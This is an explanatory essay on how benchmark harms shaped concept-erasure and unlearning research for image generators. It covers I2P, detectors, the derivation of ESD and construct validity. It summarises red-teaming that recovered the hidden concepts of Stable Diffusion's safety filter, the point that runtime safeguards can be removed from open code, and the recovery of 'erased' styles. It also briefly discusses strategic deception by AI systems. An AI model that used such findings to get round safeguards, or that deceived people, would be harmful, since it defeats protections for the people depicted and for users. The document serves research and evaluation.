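# How the choice of benchmark harm shapes which AI safety methods get developed

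## Benchmark harms, target concepts and the methods tested on them

A benchmark harm is a harm that researchers use to test an AI safety method and compare it with other methods. For methods that stop image generators from producing unwanted pictures, common benchmark harms are nudity, the style of a named painter and the likeness of a celebrity. Safety researchers also worry about harms that are much harder to test for, such as a chatbot that deceives its user or supplies the missing step in a recipe for a poison. Researchers have to choose a harm before they can show that a method works, and their choice may influence what they build.

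A person or a program can find an exposed body part by examining an image, but identifying a lie requires information beyond the sentence itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is stating something one believes to be false, intending the listener to take it as true. Someone who repeats a false report in good faith is therefore not lying, while a true statement can be a lie. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, convinced that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but under this definition the prisoner has still lied.

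### What a safety benchmark consists of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In the language-model benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the correct one. A safety benchmark for a generative model usually has prompts that tend to elicit the harm, a detector (an automatic classifier that labels each output as containing the harm or not) and a score that summarizes those labels.

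Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built such a benchmark for images that are "not safe for work". They took four collections of prompts, the largest of which, I2P, holds 4,703, and ran them through the image generator Stable Diffusion. Three annotators labelled each of the resulting 8,015 images for nudity, violence and horror. The team then compared several classifiers with the human labels. One of them, NudeNet, specialises in exposed body parts. For the main comparison they chose a visual question-answering model, which needs only a description in words of what to look for. Their main score is the erasure proportion, the share of harmful outputs that disappear after a method is applied:

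$$EP = \frac{N_{\text{origin}} - N}{N_{\text{origin}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{origin}}$ is the number of images from the original model that the detector flags, and $N$ is the number it flags after the change. If the count falls from 1,000 to 200, the erasure proportion is 80%. The proportion is negative if the detector flags more images after the change than before, as happened with one method that scored −5.44% on prompts from the forum 4chan.

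Developers want a detector because testing their methods produces too many images to label by hand. Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods, which would produce more than 100,000 images at the same number of images per prompt. Annotators could label the first 8,015, but labeling the rest, or starting again each time a developer changed a setting, would be impractical. The detector also scores rival methods on the same scale, and their overall scores in this comparison ranged from about 5% to about 92%.

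A generator that returned a black square for every prompt would score 100% on erasure, so a benchmark also needs to measure what the model should still be able to draw. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary prompts to check image quality and how well the images matched the prompts. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), most existing benchmarks emphasise how strongly a concept is erased and test only to a limited extent what the model can still do afterwards, such as drawing things that merely resemble the erased concept.

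### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Most image methods in this field work on diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. During training, developers repeatedly add a little random noise to a real image until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at each stage. To generate a new picture, the program starts from random noise and subtracts the predicted noise a little at a time until an image emerges.

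An image can consist of several million pixel values, and processing all of them at every diffusion step takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, moved the diffusion process into a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end.

A network called a text encoder converts the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. At each denoising step, a mechanism called cross-attention computes how relevant each word is to each location in the unfinished image and mixes in information from the relevant words. Many systems also predict the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference between the two. This technique, classifier-free guidance, makes the image match the prompt more closely.

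An image model stores what it has learned about nudity or Van Gogh in numerical weights that it also uses to generate other pictures. Methods for removing a concept therefore assume that the model's internal representations keep different concepts at least partly separate. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) states this assumption explicitly.

### Concept erasure and unlearning

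Concept erasure means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a target concept, the specific thing the method's user wants removed. Xie and colleagues use "concept" broadly, including the Eiffel Tower, a painter's style, freedom, violence and nudity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) dates the first erasure method for text-to-image diffusion models, Erased Stable Diffusion, to 2023.

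The main alternative to erasure is a filter that checks prompts or finished pictures from outside the model. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present erasure as a proactive replacement for such filters. Some of the methods they survey retrain part of the model, others compute an edit to its weights directly, and others leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates the picture. This last kind takes little compute, but Chen and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an open-source model can remove it by changing a few lines of code.

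Steering away from a concept during generation also involves a trade-off common across the field. The steering signal for "unsafe content" combines many visual features. As a result, according to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), weak guidance fails to neutralise the concept, while aggressive guidance suppresses harmless features and degrades the image.

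After a developer erases "dog" from a diffusion model, a prompt for a dog may produce a picture without one. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, note that the model may have lost the ability to generate dogs, or may still have it and only avoid generating them when the word appears in the prompt. A detector cannot distinguish these two meanings of "erased", so the erasure proportion is the same for both. The difference may not matter to a user who types ordinary prompts, but it matters a great deal if someone tries to bring the concept back.

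Unlearning, the counterpart for language models, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain knowledge. Developers specify a forget set of material the model should lose and usually a retain set of material it should keep. Under the strict aim stated in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the model should show no knowledge of the forget set and perform as well as before on unrelated tasks.

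*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals of unlearning, removal and suppression. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data. The most reliable way to do this is to train a new model without that data, which is very expensive. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely but leaves the old training in place. Most unlearning methods for generative AI aim at suppression. Removing data does not guarantee that a model will stop producing related outputs. The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still produce recognisable images of him because the training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

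### Construct validity and harms that depend on context

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A detector can be accurate and still give a score with poor construct validity if what it detects differs from what the researchers care about.

For example, a lie detector that checks a chatbot's statements against an encyclopedia would measure falsehood rather than lying. Even if it never made a mistake about what was true, it would pass Sartre's prisoner, who meant to deceive but happened to say something true, and flag a person who repeated a false report in good faith.

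The gap is smaller for nudity, because nudity is at least visible in the image. But the same body might appear in an anatomy textbook or in a fake image of a real person who never agreed to it, and the pixels don't show whether the person consented. A nudity score therefore has high construct validity as a measure of visible bodies but lower validity as a measure of harmful images.

A context-dependent harm cannot be judged from the output alone, because it depends on who is involved, on consent, on purpose or on what the model believes. Chen and colleagues use the term differently when they call horror "abstract and context-dependent", because a picture often conveys it through mood and symbols instead of blood or body parts. That makes horror hard for a program to recognise, but a person can still recognise it by looking at the picture, which would not be enough to establish consent.

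Dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm, is fully context-dependent. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. They also imagine a user who has nearly everything needed to make such a molecule and asks the model about the one remaining reaction. The answer may be innocuous on its own. Its danger comes from what the user already knows and intends, neither of which appears in the answer.

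Barez and colleagues describe a scale of difficulty for unlearning targets. It starts with specific training examples, which developers can identify, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents. Further along are knowledge whose safety depends on context and abilities that arise when a model combines harmless pieces. The further along the scale a target is, the harder it is to write down a forget set for it at all.

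Deception is hard even to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and each label requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. Annotators could not settle what a model believed by reading its answer and taking a majority vote, the way three annotators could settle whether a picture showed nudity.

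### Three claims about the influence of a benchmark harm

The idea that benchmark harms shape safety research combines three claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another. Naming the claims makes them easier to distinguish.

The measurement claim, that the benchmark harm decides what researchers measure, is the easiest of the three to establish and the least surprising. Supporting it requires an inventory of tests and the harms they leave out, and such inventories exist. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks that their designers had defined in advance. They add that current benchmarks rely mostly on fixed prompts chosen with ease of measurement in mind. In a wider review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 12.3%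 drew their items solely from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% did so in part. Researchers sometimes record why they omitted a harm. Chen and colleagues, for example, left out politically and legally sensitive topics partly because reliable detection was too difficult.

According to the design claim, the benchmark harm also influences how researchers build their methods. Supporting this claim would require more than a list of benchmarks. One would have to trace particular choices, such as the words that define the target or the part of the network that the method alters, back to the harm on which researchers tested the method. A comparison with methods that other teams developed on a different harm would be better still. Popularity is weak evidence, since nudity tests and erasure methods could have spread together simply because Stable Diffusion was free to download. Bean and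 colleagues write that benchmarks "set the direction of future research", but their review assumes this and does not test it. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) provides more direct evidence, observing that researchers proposed several evaluation methods for concept erasure alongside their own erasure methods, and warning that this makes arbitrary evaluation possible. Such cases show that the same researchers can develop both the test and the method, but not which influenced the other.

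The strongest claim is the transfer claim, that methods designed on the benchmark harm fail on other harms. To test it, researchers must apply the same method to a second harm, tune it with equal care and use a detector whose accuracy on that harm they know. Even then, a bad result may only mean that the second harm is harder and every method does badly on it. To attribute the failure to the choice of benchmark, researchers would also want to see a method developed on the second harm succeed on it.

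None of these claims implies the next. Researchers could measure only nudity and still develop methods so general that the choice of benchmark made no difference. A method could be heavily shaped by its benchmark and still work on other harms. And methods could fail on deception for reasons unrelated to nudity, in which case a different benchmark would not have helped.

### The case for starting with a narrow problem

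Most sciences began with a small problem that somebody could measure. Gregor Mendel counted round and wrinkled peas and found patterns of inheritance that also apply to many other organisms. On this view, an exposed body part is a sensible place to start because people can mostly agree on whether it is there. A researcher who began with deception would have trouble telling a good method from a bad one.

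Critics of current benchmarks accept much of this. Yu and colleagues write that benchmarks reveal vulnerabilities and have clearly contributed to the field. Barez and colleagues call simple measures of unlearning useful and standardizable, but unsuitable where safety depends on the result. They also regard deleting personal data as the most viable use of unlearning, because the target is specific, identifiable data. Smith and colleagues argue similarly that researchers can measure flattery in a chatbot's behaviour, so developers can probably reduce it with ordinary changes to training.

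The harms that are convenient to use as benchmarks are also real. Fake sexual images hurt the people they depict, and a method that prevented them would be worth having even if it did nothing to help detect lies.

Someone who takes this view can accept the measurement claim and the design claim, since a young field has to measure something and build for it. The disagreement is over transfer. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that starting in simple settings and hoping for generalisation has worked in many areas of machine learning, but they regard that hope as separate from the problem they raise. Testing whether a detector developed on simple deception also catches strategic deception still requires trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

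## Why nudity, artists' styles and named people became the standard test cases

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022. Anyone could download the model and run it at home, where no company could check the prompts or the pictures. Over the next two years, researchers who wanted to control what such models draw settled on a few targets: nudity, the styles of particular painters and the likenesses of celebrities. People outside research had already complained about such images, and the images were also easy to test for. Because the same targets usually met both criteria, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

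### What people objected to first

The model's developers made the first choice about what to block. Three days before the public release they added a safety filter that examines each finished picture. A separate network called CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, converts the picture $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$. The filter compares that list with 17 stored lists, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, which the developers had computed from words or phrases for unwanted content. It blacks out the picture if

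$$\cos(e(x), c_i) > \tau_i \quad \text{for any } i.$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for concept $i$.

The developers published the 17 lists of numbers but not the words they represented. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words by running likely candidates through CLIP and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 referred to sex or nudity. Three further entries described children, and the filter applied stricter thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts to any picture that resembled one of them. The filter had no entry for violence or gore, so it let through violent pictures, including ones of children.

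The developers had therefore prioritized filtering nudity before anyone published an erasure method or a benchmark for one. The filter doesn't show why they did, but later researchers inherited that priority along with the model.

Rando and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion let users generate realistic images of real people, including public figures, in any scene they could describe. OpenAI's rival system, DALL·E, prohibited realistic images of real people at the time.

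Artists had a different complaint, that users could produce passable imitations of their work by adding "in the style of" and the artist's name to a prompt. In January 2023, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and two other companies in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites the artists' lawsuit and the spread of explicit images as reasons for developing Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. McKernan, one of the plaintiffs, was also one of the five targets in the paper's experiment on artistic style.

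Researchers wanted a new kind of remedy for practical reasons. Users could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter because its code was public. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers had removed explicit pictures from the training data and retrained the model. This took 150,000 hours of processor time, and the model still produced nudity.

### A name, a detector and cheap prompts

Nudity, painters and celebrities were practical test cases because each had a short name, an automatic detector and prompts that were easy to obtain. Public concern alone cannot explain their selection, since people also object to violent and hateful pictures.

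Having a name matters because many erasure methods start from text. ESD, for example, needs only a short description of the target and no example pictures. "Nudity", "Van Gogh" and "Taylor Swift" work because the model has learned to connect those words with a certain appearance. "A picture its subject never agreed to" would not work, because such pictures share no appearance that the model could learn to leave out.

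Some researchers have made these requirements part of the definition of a concept. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce an erasure method called CeFlune in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*. They count a kind of content, a person's identity or a visual feature as a concept only if it can be described in words and recognised in the finished picture. Under that definition, a harm that nobody can recognise from the image is not a concept, so a method for erasing concepts need not address it.

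Recognition usually means automatic recognition. CeFlune and two other methods from 2026, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, and Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, describe, all rely on a ready-made classifier or model for each type of target:

| Target concept | Automatic detector |
|---|---|
| Nudity | NudeNet, which locates exposed body parts, or a model that answers questions about images |
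| Van Gogh's style | A classifier trained on WikiArt, a large online art collection |
| Taylor Swift's likeness | The Celebrity Detector from the company GIPHY |
| Church, garbage truck, parachute, tench | A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs |

The detector can even influence which artist researchers choose. For their experiment on style, Gandikota and colleagues picked artists and artistic subjects that people had reported Stable Diffusion imitating, and they asked people to judge the results. Participants saw five real works by an artist and a sixth image, which might be another real work, a work by a similar artist or a generated picture. They rated the sixth image's similarity from 1 to 5. Such a study takes time and money, and a team has to repeat it for every new method.

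Later teams replaced the participants with the WikiArt classifier and often tested on Van Gogh rather than on artists with a complaint. Van Gogh died in 1890, and his paintings are long out of copyright. In the AEGIS paper, Li and colleagues say the purpose of erasing styles is to reduce the risk of copyright infringement, then use Van Gogh as their representative case. A method that removes his style might remove McKernan's just as well. But Van Gogh is far more famous, and a model may store a style that appears in thousands of reproductions in its training data differently from one that appears much less often.

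Similarly, tests based on people's names work best for celebrities. Xiang and colleagues count Taylor Swift as recovered when the Celebrity Detector's top prediction for a face is Taylor Swift. Fake images can harm private individuals too, but a detector of famous faces will not recognise them, and a prompt containing their names is unlikely to produce their likeness.

Prompts have also become very easy to produce. In the AEGIS experiments, GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts for each type of object. For CeFlune, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write the prompts, generated five images from each with the original model and kept a prompt only if the detector found the concept in all five. They then drew 200 prompts per concept at random from those that remained. This ensures that there is something to erase, but it also means that they used the same detector to filter the prompts and to score the results.

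The table includes objects that raise no public concern, such as garbage trucks and the tench, a freshwater fish. Researchers use them to check whether a method works on more than nudity and painting styles, and because a classifier for them already exists. A harmless concept can therefore become a standard test because it is convenient, provided it has a name and a detector.

### How a test with seven categories became a test for nudity

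I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", was meant to cover harms beyond nudity. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) built it around seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion users' images and prompts, for 26 keywords and phrases describing these categories. They took the prompts behind the top 250 images from each search, which left 4,703 after duplicates were removed. Most look innocent, and an automatic tool for scoring offensive language rated only 1.5% of them as toxic.

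The team generated ten images from each prompt and ran two detectors on them. One, Q16, looks for many kinds of inappropriate content. The other was NudeNet, which they used to find exposed genitalia. If either detector flagged an image, it counted as inappropriate:

| Category of prompt | Images flagged, original model | Images flagged, strongest protection |
|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 52% | 13% |
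| Violence | 43% | 14% |
| Hate | 40% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 7% |
| Sexual | 35% | 6% |
| Harassment | 34% | 9% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 6% |

Sexual prompts ranked fifth out of seven, so these results don't show that nudity was the main problem. The figures include false alarms, and the right-hand column gives the team's rough estimates of their rates.

Schramowski and colleagues had already narrowed what they tested for. They began by defining inappropriate content broadly, as anything that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety when viewed directly. They acknowledged that this depends on culture, setting and the individual viewer, and considered only images showing "tangible acts". Their two detectors narrowed the test further, because neither could tell whether an image was hateful. The 40% for hate is therefore the share of images from hate-related prompts that looked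 inappropriate for any reason, not the share that expressed hatred.

The protection in the right-hand column was also broad. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the model away from unwanted content while it generates a picture. For all seven categories, the team described that content with the same list of 20 terms, including "humiliation", "theft", "vandalism", "cruelty" and "nudity".

Gandikota and colleagues used the I2P prompts more narrowly, running them through two versions of Stable Diffusion and counting the images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 such images, and version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417. When they compared ESD with Safe Latent Diffusion, they replaced the latter's 20-term list with the single concept they wanted to erase. This was a reasonable way to give both methods the same task, but it meant that a general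 safety method was tested only on erasing single concepts.

Researchers still use I2P to test for nudity. Li and colleagues list three kinds of test for AEGIS, on nudity, style and objects, and take the nudity prompts from I2P. Chen and colleagues report that most of the methods they compared, including SalUn, SelfD and MACE, were originally tested on nudity and no other kind of unsafe content. Some erasure papers also tested artists, celebrities or objects.

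Counting only nudity misses most of the unsafe images that Chen and colleagues' annotators found. They examined one image for each I2P prompt and found nudity in 15.52%, violence in 10.14% and horror in 20.67%, with at least one of the three in 41.02%. This means 25.5% of the images were unsafe but contained no nudity. A method could therefore remove every nude image and still leave about 62% of the unsafe ones.

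Convenience probably explains part of this narrowing. NudeNet detects particular body parts, whereas Q16 gives a general result that is hard to tie to any one concept. I2P's own category labels were also a problem. Chen and colleagues found significant inconsistencies when they reviewed the labels by hand, and had to relabel the images. But the developers had also put nudity first in their filter, and the history of I2P alone cannot show whether researchers would have chosen it even if an equally good violence detector had been available.

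### Why hate and extremism were left out

Chen and colleagues provide clearer evidence that measurement can decide which harms researchers study. They wanted to cover more than nudity, so they included violence and horror. They also considered hateful and extremist content but left it out because, they explain, these themes are "highly context-dependent and often lack distinctive visual signatures". Judging them without text or other information about the situation would be subjective and hard to standardise.

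In preparatory work, Chen and colleagues collected 84 keywords for unsafe content from nine sources, had a language model write prompts with them and looked at the pictures that Stable Diffusion produced. Some keywords were harmful in the prompt but produced nothing visibly harmful in the image. A prompt about discrimination, for example, might produce an ordinary picture of a person, with no sign of unfair treatment. The prompts from the forum 4chan had the same problem on a larger scale. All scored above 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity, yet they produced the lowest share of unsafe images of the four prompt collections. The researchers suggest that many of these prompts expressed opinions or gave the model too little to draw.

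Appearance also influenced the categories that remained. The team placed self-harm under violence because the two look alike. That makes sense for an automatic detector, but the harms differ. People who worry about pictures of self-harm are often thinking of vulnerable viewers who might imitate what they see. A method that removes blood might still leave a picture that encourages self-harm.

Leaving out hate was defensible, because a score for removing hateful images means little if annotators cannot agree on which images are hateful. Chen and colleagues also stated the omission openly, which more benchmark developers should do. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (34%) explicitly identify the risks they do not cover. But if benchmarks omit hate because no reliable detector exists, a team that reduces hateful images gets no credit in the standard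 comparison, and developers have less reason to build the detector.

### Why the same targets are still in use

By 2026 researchers could justify the standard targets by citing earlier research. In the AEGIS paper, Li and colleagues introduce their tests on nudity, style and objects with the words "following prior works" and cite eight papers. They justify their choice of Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 and 2.1 the same way, citing 13. They also give reasons for two of the tests, harmful content for nudity and copyright for style.

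Also in 2026, Xiang and colleagues evaluated VisualErase by erasing Van Gogh's style, Taylor Swift and nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The CeFlune paper did the most to update the models, adding several newer image generators, but it kept the old target concepts: nudity, Van Gogh and the four objects from the table above, again "following prior studies". Testing on newer generators is unusual. Li and colleagues list 22 earlier erasure methods, of which 19 had been shown to work on the first generation of Stable Diffusion and only one on Stable Diffusion 3.

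Researchers reuse these test cases for practical reasons as well as out of habit. To show that a new method is better than its rivals, a team needs the rivals' results on the same target. For the Van Gogh test in the AEGIS paper, Li and colleagues compared their method only with those whose developers had also tested Van Gogh, because some had reported no results for style. Xiang and colleagues used other teams' publicly released altered models where available, so each of their tables contains a different selection of rivals. A team that tested a new harm would have no earlier results to use or altered models to download, so it would have to run every competing method itself. Reviewers might then reasonably ask whether it had tuned those methods as carefully as its own.

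Testing methods in a new setting takes a manageable amount of work. For their tests on Stable Diffusion 3, Li and colleagues adapted four older methods to the model themselves and ran several others from published code. A team could do the same for a new harm, but it would also need prompts and a detector.

Safety benchmarks in general show a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks in their review by how well researchers understood the risks they tested. Of these, 81% tested only risks defined in advance. Another 33 benchmarks searched for new forms of a risk researchers had anticipated, such as unfamiliar prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. Five covered problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks, and two looked for risks nobody had foreseen.

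Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) also used the proportion of outputs that passed or failed as their main or only score. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Nudity suits pass-or-fail scoring because a detector can give a yes-or-no answer for every picture.

Bean and colleagues' review of language-model benchmarks also found that 39% took at least some of their items from readily accessible datasets. Statisticians call this convenience sampling, which means using the material at hand instead of drawing a sample that represents the whole problem. I2P is a mild example, since its prompts came from one website's search results and so reflect what the early users of one model liked to generate.

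These reviews show that known risks, yes-or-no scores and convenient data are common. They cannot show that convenience caused any particular choice, since a designer might test a known risk because they consider it serious.

### Do-able problems, chess and borrowed datasets

Scholars of science have described similar choices in other fields. In *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), the sociologist Joan Fujimura argued that a problem becomes "do-able", meaning that scientists can solve it, when three levels of work align: the experiment, the laboratory that carries it out, and the wider world of colleagues, sponsors and regulators who have to care about the result.

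Nudity fits Fujimura's account closely. The experiment is simple because NudeNet can score the results. A small laboratory can run it, since the model is free and ESD needs only 1,000 small training steps. The public, the courts and other researchers all took an interest. The account also explains why hate dropped out, as there was plenty of concern about it but no workable experiment. It explains the garbage truck less well, because nobody outside research cares about it, though other researchers are arguably part of the wider world too, and they do care whether a method works on ordinary objects.

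In *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the historian Nathan Ensmenger examined how a convenient problem shaped the methods that researchers built. AI researchers liked to call chess the *Drosophila* of their field, after the fruit fly that geneticists used to study heredity. Ensmenger argued that chess taught researchers less about intelligence in general than the fruit fly taught geneticists about heredity. Chess programs competed in tournaments, and the way to win was to search through enormous numbers of possible moves, so researchers became very good at this kind of search.

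Concept erasure shares some features with chess, including a fixed task, a numerical score and rivals trying to beat it. The comparison suggests, but cannot establish, what the previous section called the design claim, that a benchmark harm influences how researchers build their methods. Evidence for that claim has to come from the erasure methods themselves. The two fields also differ because preventing fake sexual images would solve a pressing social problem, whereas playing excellent chess does not.

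*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced which datasets machine-learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020. It found that groups working on the same task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, and that researchers often borrowed datasets created for a different task. The history of I2P fits both patterns, since erasure researchers adopted it from a broader project and then used it mainly for nudity. The study helps to explain why a test persists once it is established. It does little to explain why nudity became established, and its data predate Stable Diffusion.

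Of the three accounts, Fujimura's best explains why these test cases were first chosen, because it requires public concern and practical convenience to coincide. Koch and colleagues' findings are more useful for the years after 2023, when precedent had become a reason to use the same test cases.

### The case for the standard targets

Nudity and the likenesses of real people are connected to serious harm, although critics of these tests can make the choice sound arbitrary. Chen and colleagues point to a growing business in putting AI-generated faces on other people's adult content, and to images of people manipulated without their permission. Artists whose names work as prompts face a different injury, since a cheap imitation can reduce the value of their work. On this view, researchers began with nudity, artists and celebrities because people were already being hurt, and it was good luck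 that a detector existed.

User demand partly supports this argument. Yu and colleagues found that sexual content accounted for 5.93% of requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, compared with 0.79% for violence and extremism, 0.14% for hateful or toxic content and 0.05% for self-harm. Users of image generators may behave differently from chatbot users. One request about self-harm may also matter more than many requests for erotic fiction. Still, if the aim is to prevent the largest number of unwanted outputs, sexual content is a sensible place to start.

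A nudity detector can also reveal harms that no single picture could show, such as a model sexualising Asian women more than others. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts that combined a country's name or adjective with the word "body", for instance "japanese body". They generated 100 images for each of 50 countries and used NudeNet to count the nude ones. The average was 35%, but for Japan it was over 75%. In the training data, 90% of the 100 images closest to "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

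This defence applies to living artists and real celebrities, who can lose commissions or have their reputations damaged, but not to some of the other targets, such as Van Gogh, who is dead, or the tench, which is a fish. Researchers who use those targets have to argue that they are good stand-ins for something that matters, or that they are useful for checking that a method works at all.

Shared targets make this second use possible. Because so many teams have tried to erase Van Gogh from the same model, Xiang and colleagues could test nine earlier or competing versions of it, including the unaltered original, against seven ways of bringing his style back. With ordinary prompts, the classifier recognised Van Gogh in only 2% of ESD's images, compared with 76% of the original model's. When the researchers used a technique that reconstructs the style without any text, the recovery rate was 60%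 for ESD, 46% for a later method called STEREO, and zero for VisualErase. If every team had chosen a different painter, it would have been much harder to see that the early methods had hidden the style instead of removing it, or that later ones had improved.

Comparisons of this kind also require an estimate of how much scores vary by chance, which many benchmarks do not provide. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Such estimates matter when scores are close. In the CeFlune paper, CeFlune removed the concept from 96.83% of images and STEREO from 96.33%, averaged over six targets on Stable Diffusion 1.4. With 200 prompts for each target, the difference is six images out of 1,200.

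## How the target concept enters the design of an erasure method

An erasure method needs the target concept in a form a program can compute with. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses only the concept's name. Some later methods also need a harmless substitute, a set of example images or an outline of the image area to suppress. Researchers can easily supply these for nudity, Van Gogh or Taylor Swift, so the requirements are a good place to look for a benchmark harm's influence on design.

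### From a name to a training target

Gandikota and colleagues derived ESD from a description of the images they wanted the edited model to generate. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, generates the image $x$. Let $c$ be the concept's name, such as "nudity", and $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ the probability that this name fits the image. The edited model, with weights $\theta$, should then follow

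$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to" and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two images, and the name fits one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the edited model should generate the second image nine times as often as the first. With $\eta = 3$, it should do so 729 times as often.

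Nobody has to train a classifier to supply $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$, because Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of the image generator itself:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(x)}$$

Here $P(x \mid c)$ is the probability of generating the image when the prompt is $c$. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. The next step is to take the gradient with respect to the image, which is the direction of change that raises the probability fastest. $P(c)$ is the same for every image, so it drops out:

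$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

A diffusion model already computes these gradients in another form, since its job is to predict the noise in an unfinished image. According to a statistical result called Tweedie's formula, the predicted noise is the gradient multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the denoising step. Replacing each gradient with a noise prediction $\epsilon$ gives ESD's training target:

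$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)]$$

The symbol $x_t$ is the unfinished image at step $t$. The original model predicts $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)$ without a prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c)$ when prompted with the concept's name, so the brackets contain what the name adds to the prediction. The arrow means training moves the edited model's prediction, on the left, towards the value on the right. If one value in the prediction is 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with "nudity", the name adds 0.2. The edited model should then predict 0.3 for $\eta = 1$, or −0.1 for $\eta = 3$.

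In each training step, the edited model partly generates an image from the prompt $c$. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once without it. The program combines the two predictions as above and adjusts the edited model to match the result. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each concept, without photographs or human labels.

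The method works only if the name changes the original model's prediction. If the prediction were the same with and without the name, the term in brackets would be zero and training would change nothing.

Erasing a description of a concept can weaken the concept itself, even if the description doesn't name it. Gandikota and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", each from a separate copy of the model. They then asked for the Eiffel Tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, about half as many.

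### Different layers for artists and for nudity

The derivation describes every image the model generates, but training corrects the model only when the prompt is $c$. Whether the correction spreads to other prompts depends on which weights training adjusts. Gandikota and colleagues chose different weights for different targets.

Stable Diffusion reads the prompt through its cross-attention layers, but its other layers help draw an object even if the prompt never mentions it. Researchers compared two prompts that both produced a car, only one of which contained the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the word was present, while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, contributed in both cases.

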